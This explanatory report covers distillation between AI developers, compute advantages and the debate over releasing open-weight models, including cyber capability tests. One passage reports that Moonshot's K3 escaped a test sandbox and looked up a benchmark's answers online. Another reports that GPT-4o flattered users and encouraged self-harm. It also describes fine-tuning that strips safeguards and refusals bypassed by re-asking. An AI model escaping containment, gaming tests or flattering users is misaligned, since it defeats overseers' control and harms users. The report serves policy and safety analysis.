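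Rich laboratories can test more ideas at the scale where those ideas matter, and they produced the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models. Some methods, including the transformer, also save more compute in larger runs. Still, scarcity may make poorer laboratories more inventive, a possibility Epoch AI takes seriously. DeepSeek was short of compute when it developed latent attention and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. A laboratory with smaller runs also loses less when a risky idea fails.

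Epoch AI's argument shows that shared knowledge cannot easily reduce a leader's advantage below its lead in compute. But sharing can still make a difference, because secrecy can raise the advantage well above that level. If a leader has ten times a follower's compute and secret methods that triple its efficiency, its effective advantage is thirtyfold, and publishing the methods would reduce it to tenfold. How much secrecy adds in practice depends on how much leaders know that others don't, which they have good reason not to reveal.

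Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure this from outside. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted the equation

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + period + developer + remainder

where y is a model's score and C its training compute. The period term captures improvement common to all developers, and the developer term captures lasting differences between them. Dividing a term by β and raising 10 to the result turns it into an equivalent multiple of compute. Between the first and last periods the common term rose by 0.692, and β was 0.789, so shared progress was worth a factor of 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5. Developers differed by more than that. Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently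 as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times.

The factor of 7.5 is uncertain because it varies widely with the models included. Among the 122 models from major developers, the same conversion gives 2.2, and the underlying term is not statistically distinguishable from zero. For the larger half of those models, the conversion gives about 50. Like the yearly efficiency rates, the factor also combines what laboratories learned from each other with what they found independently.

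Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. The best model in their first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in their last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In the units of the equation's left-hand side, more compute added 2.9 to the improvement between the two models, shared progress added 0.7, and the difference between the two companies added 0.3. GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards, which subtracted 1.3.

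Those numbers rely on an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, which is almost certainly too high. At the prices used earlier for a 2026 run, that much compute would have cost about $9 billion, nearly twice what OpenAI spent on all development compute in 2024. If the true figure was a tenth of the estimate, the contribution of compute falls to about 2.1, still three times that of shared progress. Compute also remained the largest factor when Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without any estimates from the same source. However, their data exclude reasoning models, and reasoning was the one recent advance that Epoch AI thought might be worth a tenfold difference in compute.

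Below the frontier, the compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell about fiftyfold, with shared progress and company-specific methods contributing roughly equally. That figure somewhat overstates the drop, because it ends with NVIDIA's Minitron 4B, which was cut down from a larger model, and it doesn't seem to include the compute used to train that larger model. Even so, shared knowledge appears to help developers who want to reach last year's level much more than those trying to lead.

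*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) is more optimistic about the long run. It argues that progress available to everyone will eventually let developers with small budgets, which it calls "meek", catch up. Diminishing returns make this plausible. If a model's prediction error above an unavoidable minimum is aC^(−α), where C is effective compute, a developer with a tenth of the compute has an error larger by aC^(−α)(10^α − 1), and this difference shrinks as C grows for both. The result holds even if some methods help large runs more, and it requires only that shared progress never stops completely. But catching up may take a very long time. If α is 0.1, both developers need about a thousand times more effective compute to halve the difference, and a small difference in prediction error can still matter a great deal on hard tasks.

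The actual lag between leaders and followers is consistent with shared methods helping followers keep pace but not catch up. If better methods triple efficiency each year and compute grows fivefold, effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold. A follower with the same methods, a tenth of the compute and the same growth rate would then stay about ten months behind. Without the leader's improvements in method, it would fall further behind every year. Epoch AI found a roughly steady lag for Chinese and open models, and *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that its model is about three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning. That is shorter than ten months, perhaps because DeepSeek has more than a tenth of the leaders' compute, because its benchmarks overstate its model's ability, or because followers also learn directly from the leaders' models.

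There is moderate evidence that sharing keeps poorer developers within reach of the frontier, but little evidence that it lets them overtake the leaders. This could change if leaders gain more from using AI in their own research. In April 2026, Epoch AI described those gains as noticeable but not yet game-changing. It expected them to grow within a few years and to widen the gap in ability between leaders and other developers, even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

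## Learning from another developer's model

A developer can also save compute by using another developer's finished model, even without knowing how it was built. One way is distillation, which means training its own model on the other model's answers. This works even if the other model is closed, as long as the developer can send it questions. If the weights are public, the developer can instead download them and continue the training.

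### Starting from open weights

A developer that starts from open weights skips pre-training. Training the base model of DeepSeek's R1 took most of the compute, and that model is public, so another company could start its own post-training from it. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (NVIDIA, 2026), the July 2026 industry letter in support of open models, emphasizes this saving. Its signatories argue that startups, universities and public bodies can build on advanced models "without training one from scratch".

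The developer also inherits the model's size, its licence and the gaps in its knowledge. It can't easily make the model much larger or redesign it without giving up most of the saving. Further training is therefore a cheap way to specialise a public model, but it is poorly suited to producing something far better than any public model.

Developers often combine open weights with distillation, using the open model as the "student" and a stronger model as the "teacher".

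### How distillation works

The developer first chooses queries, usually tasks that the student does badly and preferably ones with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming problems. It then sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, with the working if the teacher shows it. To filter the answers, the developer can run the code, compare results with known solutions or have another model score the text, and it discards whatever fails. Finally, it trains the student to reproduce the remaining answers, as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

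A small project from Shanghai Jiao Tong University followed these steps, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. In a November 2024 paper, the researchers described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with a cheaper OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-72B. They paid for each answer once and could reuse it as often as they liked. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this appealed to teams short of computing power.

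A teacher model can supply answers for the student to imitate. It can also write tasks for the student's reinforcement learning, or grade the student's attempts in place of a reward model.

The word "distillation" also has a narrower meaning, which is why Epoch AI considers it inaccurate for training on text. In the narrower sense, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. Before producing each token, the teacher gives every token v in its vocabulary a probability p(v), and the student gives it q(v). A developer that can see the teacher's probabilities trains the student to minimise

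−Σ p(v) log q(v)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A developer that has only the text knows which token y the teacher picked, and minimises −log q(y).

Suppose the teacher gives "so" a probability of 0.7, "therefore" 0.2 and "thus" 0.1. From the full probabilities, the student learns that all three words are acceptable and in what proportion, while a single sentence shows it only one of them. Because the teacher picks each word at random according to these probabilities, its text matches them on average, so a large enough collection of text teaches the same thing, but less efficiently. Filtering the text changes what the student learns, often for the better, because the student then imitates the teacher's successful attempts instead of its typical ones.

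Matching a teacher's probabilities is easiest when its weights are public and both models divide text into the same tokens. Hosted services show at most a few of the probabilities, so developers who distill closed models mostly have to train on the text those models generate.

### What R1's students kept and lost

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several sizes of Qwen2.5. Epoch AI compares the resulting models on AIME, a competition for strong American school students; MATH, a collection of mostly easier competition problems; and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

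| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student uses nearly as many parameters per token as R1, but R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, about 21 times as many as the student. The student still scored at least 87% as high as R1 on each test.

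The smallest student kept 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME. Its GPQA score is worse than it looks, because guessing among four options would give 25%, and the student lost about four-fifths of R1's advantage over guessing. Small students apparently learn to solve routine problems much more easily than they acquire the knowledge or long chains of reasoning that harder questions need. A developer that reported only the MATH scores could make distillation look nearly lossless.

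The training itself was cheap. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 requires around 4 billion tokens of data. Training the 32-billion-parameter student on that many tokens takes 6 × 32 billion × 4 billion, or about 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly one five-thousandth of the estimate for R1. It would cost about $1,700 at the chip speed, utilisation and price used earlier for a 2026 run. This excludes the cost of generating the answers and, much more importantly, of Alibaba's pre-training of Qwen2.5.

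### How much compute distillation saves

A fairer measure is how much compute a developer would have needed to reach the same scores without a teacher. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that distillation could reduce the compute needed several-fold, but called the evidence patchy. In the R1 experiment, the saving in pre-training compute was several-fold on GPQA and several orders of magnitude on MATH, so the estimate depends heavily on the test.

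Two other cases cover a wider range of abilities. Ai2's Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers also used improvements other than distillation, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models respond quickly enough that they plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. A model with fewer parameters takes less compute to train on the same number of tokens, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether OpenAI trained the mini models on as many tokens as the larger ones.

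Epoch AI doubts that distillation saves a factor of ten across a broad range of abilities, though it can save more on a narrow one. Developers may tune distilled models to particular benchmarks, and the mini models often do worse on tests of factual recall. Copying a teacher's reasoning also doesn't fully replace trial and error. Citing the researcher Nathan Lambert, Epoch AI says a follower probably still has to build its own practice environments and run its own reinforcement learning to get reasoning that works in many settings.

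Even a modest saving from distillation could greatly narrow the gap between leaders and followers. In the earlier example, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute stayed about ten months behind. If distillation cut the compute the follower needed by a factor of four, the gap in effective compute would shrink from tenfold to 2.5-fold, and the lag would fall to about four months. That fits DeepSeek's estimate of its own lag, though distillation is only one possible reason for it.

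### Anthropic's allegations

Most of the published figures on distillation by competitors come from Anthropic, which does not offer Claude commercially in China. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot mainly targeted coding and the use of software tools, while DeepSeek focused on reasoning and on having Claude grade answers. During its campaign, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

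The largest of the three cases is almost a hundred times the size of the smallest. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange, and reports Lambert's view that this much data could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. At the same length, DeepSeek's exchanges would total about 1.2 billion tokens, less than a third of the amount needed to distil R1. Based on the February figures, distillation from Claude could plausibly have contributed to MiniMax's progress, but it is a much less convincing explanation of DeepSeek's.

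Anthropic made larger claims in September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It accused seven China-based laboratories and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. It also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and trained on the replies.

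Outsiders cannot easily check these claims, because Anthropic bases them largely on its own account and network records. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and has long argued for tighter chip controls on China. The US government has backed the general accusation. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that in a joint advisory on 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from US models since 2024. But Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities, so the advisory may not be fully independent evidence.

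DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately answer the Associated Press's request for comment on the advisory, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and said the country's progress came from its own efforts. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes a commerce ministry spokesperson defending distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones.

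People who know the industry disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms and data. American companies made distillation harder in the autumn, which provides a partial test. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because of these safeguards, according to one anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). However, it released GLM-5.4, an improved version of an existing model, that same month. The delay suggests that distillation affects the pace of Chinese development, but a single late model is limited evidence.

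### Why secrecy does not contain a hosted model

A developer that keeps its weights and methods secret can still lose part of its lead if outsiders can query its model. A competitor that collects enough of the model's answers can use them to train some of the same abilities into its own model. The competitor doesn't learn how the developer built the original model, so it still needs the developer's next model to make the next advance. The Shanghai researchers warned of this dependence in their paper.

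Developers can make the samples less useful by replacing a model's full reasoning with summaries. Anthropic tested this by training one student on the full written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of it. According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report, the first student scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, and the second scored 71.8%. Hiding the reasoning therefore makes distillation less effective, but the summaries still produced a capable student.

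Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports the company's October estimate that new safeguards had cut the data distillers harvested by 90 to 99%, and describes the evidence as early. Anthropic gave up what it called meaningful revenue by turning away paying distillers, and it warned that they would move to less protected models unless other providers did the same. Safeguards also cannot recover answers that a distiller has already saved.

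Developers can protect a model most reliably by withholding it or offering it only to selected customers. Epoch AI thinks leading developers may do this with their strongest models. They would then give up most of the income that pays for training those models.

Distillation can also turn a closed model's abilities into open weights. In July a White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Claude Fable to build Kimi K3, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). If the accusation is true, anyone who downloads K3 gets some of Fable's ability without querying Fable. Anthropic also objects that developers have released distilled models without safeguards that match the models' abilities.

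### The dispute over rules

Hardly anyone in the dispute wants to ban distillation itself. The signatories of NVIDIA's letter, who include Microsoft and Meta, call it a widely used way to improve and evaluate models. Anthropic calls it legitimate and points out that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones. Even the agencies behind the September advisory recognise it as a useful research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*.

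The letter's signatories want policymakers to target "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" and leave distillation itself alone. They worry that a broad restriction would also apply to a company shrinking its own model or a university training a student model on an open one. In the reply that Anthropic published, Amodei asked for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". Amodei argues that distillation needs much less compute than training from scratch, so it lets China build better models than its supply of chips would otherwise allow and partly defeats the chip controls. Amodei claimed only that distillation could bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones, not that it would let China draw level.

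Amodei and the signatories both call for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks", but they leave open what makes extraction unlawful. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors, but breaking a company's terms is not necessarily a crime or a theft of intellectual property, and AsiaOne notes that distillation itself is not illegal. If a company bought ordinary subscriptions under its own name and trained a rival model on millions of answers, the signatories might regard it as a matter for a contract lawsuit. Amodei would presumably want to stop an operation of that size if it were state-backed. The cases Anthropic describes are easier to condemn because they involve fraudulent accounts, but a rule aimed only at fraud would not cover a company that bought access openly.

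The US government has so far done more to accuse distillers than to regulate them. At talks in Chengdu in July, American officials warned that some distillation could amount to intellectual property theft. Chinese officials said they were open to acting against such theft but made no firm commitment. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had neither added the accused companies to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, nor issued a comprehensive policy on distillation. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had suggested that AI companies' own defences against distillation might reduce the need for government action.

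A bipartisan bill in Congress would have federal officials write guidance on defending against distillation (CyberScoop, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026). In mid-November, Hansen was still urging Congress to pass another bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026). The Senate's draft defence bill covers both distillation and further training. It would bar the Defense Department from using listed Chinese models or models substantially derived from them, which could also exclude an American product built on Kimi's weights.

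The firmest step was a Commerce Department rule, in force since 19 November, that requires licences meant to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The rule does not regulate distillation, but a distiller still needs chips to train the student model. People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Moonshot apparently still needs a great deal of compute to build its own models, whatever it has gained from other companies' models.

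## The case for and against releasing weights

Anyone can download Moonshot's Kimi K3, and the company cannot recall the copies. Even companies that campaign for open models accept that this creates a risk. The dispute is about how large the risk is and which models are too dangerous to release.

### The argument for special caution

The case for taking more care over releasing weights than over offering a hosted service has four premises:

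- The developer cannot withdraw the weights.
- Users can remove the safeguards.
- The developer cannot monitor what users do with the model.
- The model gives people dangerous abilities beyond those they could already get.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses two OpenAI models to show why open-weight models are hard to withdraw. After an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, outsiders found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done that with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading over 3 million times a month. The same problem applies to accidents that involve no malicious user. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August, Moonshot's K3 escaped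 a test sandbox and looked up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot can publish a better-behaved version, but it cannot make people who already use K3 switch to it.

Safeguards on open-weight models are easy to remove. Anyone who runs a model on their own machines can switch off the filters around it. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is a more durable safeguard, but further training can undo it, and Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. The developer also can't see how people use the model privately. Most people use a model of K3's size through a hosting company, which can watch for abuse, but a criminal with enough money can rent chips and run it privately.

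These three premises are true of almost every open-weight model, including a small translation model that could do little harm. They explain why a dangerous release would be hard to contain, but they don't show that any particular release is dangerous, so the argument depends on whether the model adds dangerous abilities. Some open models clearly add such abilities. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators are now the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

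A developer has a separate reason to wait because it can release a withheld model later but can't take back a released one. Suppose a further test would find a serious danger with probability p, releasing a model with that danger would add harm H, and users would lose benefits worth B while waiting for the result. Waiting is worthwhile if pH is greater than B. If p is 5%, the harm must be more than 20 times the lost benefits. A developer with a hosted model could launch it immediately and shut it down if the test found the danger, so it would risk only the harm done in the meantime.

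This is a good argument for delaying release when the developer expects to learn something and would act on it, but a poor one for withholding a model indefinitely, because the benefits users miss while they wait are also lost permanently.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing models and information allow. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, takes the concept from Kapoor and colleagues and warns that it can mislead because it requires a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish.

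Suppose an open model is as good at hacking as a hosted model that came out six months earlier. The open model could still help a criminal much more, because the hosted model's developer blocks some requests and closes suspicious accounts, so the criminal may never have had full use of it. Comparing the open model with the hosted model's full ability would miss this difference and show that the release adds nothing.

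The baseline also changes with time. If another developer would have released an equally capable open model three months later, the first release gives attackers only three extra months, even though nobody can withdraw it. This applies Commey's point about the time a recipient saves to harm. Developers should be careful with this reasoning because each can use the others' expected releases to excuse its own.

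Marginal risk also depends on who the attacker is. Zhang wants developers to specify this before testing, using six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A state hacking unit with its own tools may gain little from a model that would greatly increase a novice's abilities. But the largest open models are hard for novices to run. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, concludes that the danger from such models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. It adds that a professional team could remove the safeguards and republish the modified model, which ordinary users could then run without knowing how to remove the safeguards themselves.

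### How far open models trail in hacking

The most detailed public evidence concerns cyberattacks. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on two kinds of task. On 70 short exercises, such as finding software flaws or breaking weak cryptography, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. Models had five attempts at each exercise. In an attack on a simulated network, which required planning and carrying out a long series of steps, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November. AISI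 considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. It also probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

AISI then tested K3 jointly with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on a test of exploiting 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, which the strongest closed models achieved for about 20 of the 41 flaws. In a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5.

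K3 was thus well behind the frontier but ahead of other open models. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and the institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone gave it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the test provides little evidence about how K3 would perform against well-protected targets.

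The comparison also understates what K3 offers an attacker. The institutes tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, but the public gets them with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. DeepSeek's V4-Pro had earlier refused AISI's requests occasionally, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

Price also matters to attackers. At advertised rates, a long network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. V4-Pro was much weaker in that test, but an attacker who needs only one success may accept many failures.

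The danger from open-weight models can grow even if their lag behind closed models stays the same. By December, AISI judged that the gap had broadly held, but K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Neither model completed the institute's hardest network. AISI says defenders who can use the best closed models should use the lag to fix the vulnerabilities those models find, though those few months help only organisations that do the work in time.

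### What Moonshot removed from K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI tried to limit the hacking ability of K3.1 Pro before releasing its weights. The model had become steadily better at exploiting software flaws as the company scaled up post-training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

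It then measured the effect on an internal test that uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code that the model chooses. K3.1 Pro solved 81.0% of these tasks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) gives the score of a similar version without the filtering, and Constantin adds the scores of two other open models.

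| Compared with | Its score | Difference for the released K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 47.7 points higher |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 4.7 points lower |
| K3.1 Pro without filtering | 90.5% | 9.5 points lower |

Whether K3.1 Pro adds dangerous ability depends on which model it is compared with. It is far more capable than Moonshot's previous release, but on this test it adds nothing to what attackers could already do with DeepSeek's model. Without the filtering, it would have added something. The filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but left about five-sixths of the improvement over K3 in place, presumably because a model that is good at writing and debugging code can apply much of that skill to attacking it.

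Moonshot says it aims not to push forward "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with its open releases. By its account, closed models released at least three months earlier are still better at hacking than K3.1 Pro. This is a marginal-risk argument with closed models as the baseline, so it leaves out the safeguards on those models. As closed models improve, the rule also permits open models of any strength, provided they come out slightly later.

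The 81.0% is also the score of the model as released. Someone with the weights and enough chips could train it on security material again, and a test that left out this training would not show the most an attacker could get from the model.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested whether a hostile group could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, the level at which OpenAI's safety policy treats a model as seriously dangerous. It also examined whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

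To answer the first question, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained the model as an attacker might. They gathered tasks related to creating biological threats, gave the model access to web browsing, and used reinforcement learning to make it as good at the tasks as they could. For hacking, they trained it on competition puzzles that require breaking into a system. In both fields, the trained models were still weaker than OpenAI's closed o3, which was itself below the High level.

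The marginal biological risk of releasing gpt-oss-120b looked small, partly because models that anyone could download were already close to expert level on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI found that another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level on most biology tests, though Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that the release might slightly increase the biological abilities of open models. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on the laboratory test. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Kimi K2 did about as well, and the best models came within five points of the estimated score of human experts.

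OpenAI's procedure is a much better guide to the risk of open weights than a test of the unmodified model. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. OpenAI was also testing its own model, and its results don't show how risky the far stronger open models of 2026 are. AISI warns that its cyber estimates don't carry over to other fields, so there is much less public evidence about the risk that current open models add in biology.

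### When small additions accumulate

Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk across successive releases can compound into a large one, even if each looks acceptable by itself. Each developer can therefore be right that its own release adds little risk while the total grows.

Suppose every developer refuses to release any model that would raise attackers' success rate by more than 10% over the best open model available. Ten successive releases that each raise the rate by the full 10% would multiply it by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, without anyone breaking the rule, because each release raises the baseline for the next.

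One remedy is to compare each new model with what was available on a fixed date, or to set a ceiling that no open model may pass. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed what they should release. But under a fixed baseline, if ten similar models are already public, the developer of the eleventh gives up income and users by withholding it and protects almost nobody. A ceiling has the same problem, so it is useful only if most of the capable developers observe it.

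The ceiling can also change over time. Tse and colleagues would set it by weighing a model's abilities, its likely users and the conditions of its use against society's capacity to withstand the harm. With better-secured software or compulsory checks on orders for synthetic DNA, a model that is too dangerous to release today could be acceptable next year.

### The case for release

The industry letter of 24 July 2026, which NVIDIA published, makes five broad arguments for open weights. Many of its signatories would profit from wider use of open models, including NVIDIA and Dell, which sell the hardware that runs them, and Hugging Face, which hosts the downloads. Anthropic, which responded to the letter, sells a closed model.

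The signatories first argue that releasing weights widens access, because organisations can use a small specialised model for routine work and pay for a frontier model only when a problem needs one. AISI's figures support the claim about cost. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Low prices help other users as well as attackers, who can afford repeated attempts.

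Supporters of open release also argue that open weights increase competition among cloud providers, chip makers and application companies, as well as model developers. Customers can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model and avoid dependence on one supplier. AISI, which does not campaign for open release, also values having a model that no provider can change or discontinue.

One argument for releasing weights is that outside researchers can examine an open model's internal workings, find its faults and develop safeguards, while a closed model may fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. There is good evidence for the first claim. Casper and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's release of R1 enabled independent safety research on a model near the frontier, and one of AISI's teams does work that requires access to weights.

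Finally, the signatories argue that attackers will use advanced AI whatever happens, so defenders need models of comparable ability. Moonshot argues more specifically that open models help teams check old software that rarely gets a security review. The signatories also argue that if everyone else depended on a few closed models, those models would be single points of failure.

Some opponents of prohibiting weight releases accept that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace.

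### Amodei's reply

In the reply Anthropic published, Amodei agrees that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He disputes that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. The letter is more cautious than the claims he disputes. It says only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, though its signatories want policymakers to act on that possibility.

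Researchers can study an open model more thoroughly, and what they learn may protect later models, but they cannot apply a new safeguard to copies that other people already have. The signatories rely on a comparison with open-source software, where many people can find and repair a fault. That works for software because users want the repair, but someone who misuses a model can keep the old version to avoid a new safeguard.

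Amodei uses biology as an example of how a model could help attackers more than defenders. A capable model might help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case. His example of the best case is Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme for Covid-19 vaccines. Giving defenders the same model would not make vaccine factories or clinical trials much faster.

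Software is harder to judge. A defender can use a model to find a flaw and repair it before anyone exploits it, and the repair can be copied to every machine. But Zhang notes that an attacker needs only one successful exploit, while a defender has to guard every route. An early poll of experts suggested that AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term. The signatories' defence argument is still much stronger for hacking than for biology, so a policy that treats the two alike will probably be wrong about one of them.

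A developer could also give defenders vetted access to a closed model. That would answer much of the defence argument for release, but a few companies would then decide who counts as a defender, and they might leave out the volunteers who maintain an old piece of software.

Amodei wants mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. The tests would have to be global, which would require China's agreement. He does not conclude that governments should ban open weights. Stopping American businesses from using them would not stop criminals, and his greater fear, that an authoritarian state might build the strongest AI, does not depend on whether anyone publishes the model.

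In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) starts from a similar worry and proposes that the American government commit tens of billions of dollars to buying safer open models. Hedlin argues that Chinese open models will keep spreading if American developers stop releasing their own, and that the United States could share its safeguards with China as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. The plan would reduce misuse only if other developers adopted the safeguards, because an attacker can ignore the safer model and download another.

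### Options between open and closed

Developers have several ways to reduce the risk without keeping a model closed permanently. Most of them act before release.

| Option | What it can do before release | What remains once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | Reveal dangerous abilities in time to delay or cancel | Knowledge of the risk, but no control over it |
| Staged release | Give testers and defenders a head start | Any repairs they made in that time |
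| Gated access | Limit and record who gets the weights | Little, after one recipient republishes them |
| Filtered training data | Keep the model from learning some material | The gap in its knowledge, unless users fill it |
| Tamper-resistant training | Make safeguards harder to remove | Some resistance, for as long as it holds |

The other decisions depend on testing, which is still crude. Casper and colleagues, who list 16 unsolved technical problems, find no agreed procedure for testing what a model could do after an attacker modifies it. Most studies try only fine-tuning. An attacker could also merge the model with another, prune parts of it or edit its internal calculations, and a safeguard that survives one attack can fail against another. It is also unclear how anyone could test the thousands of modified versions that people upload. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor,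 who warns that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

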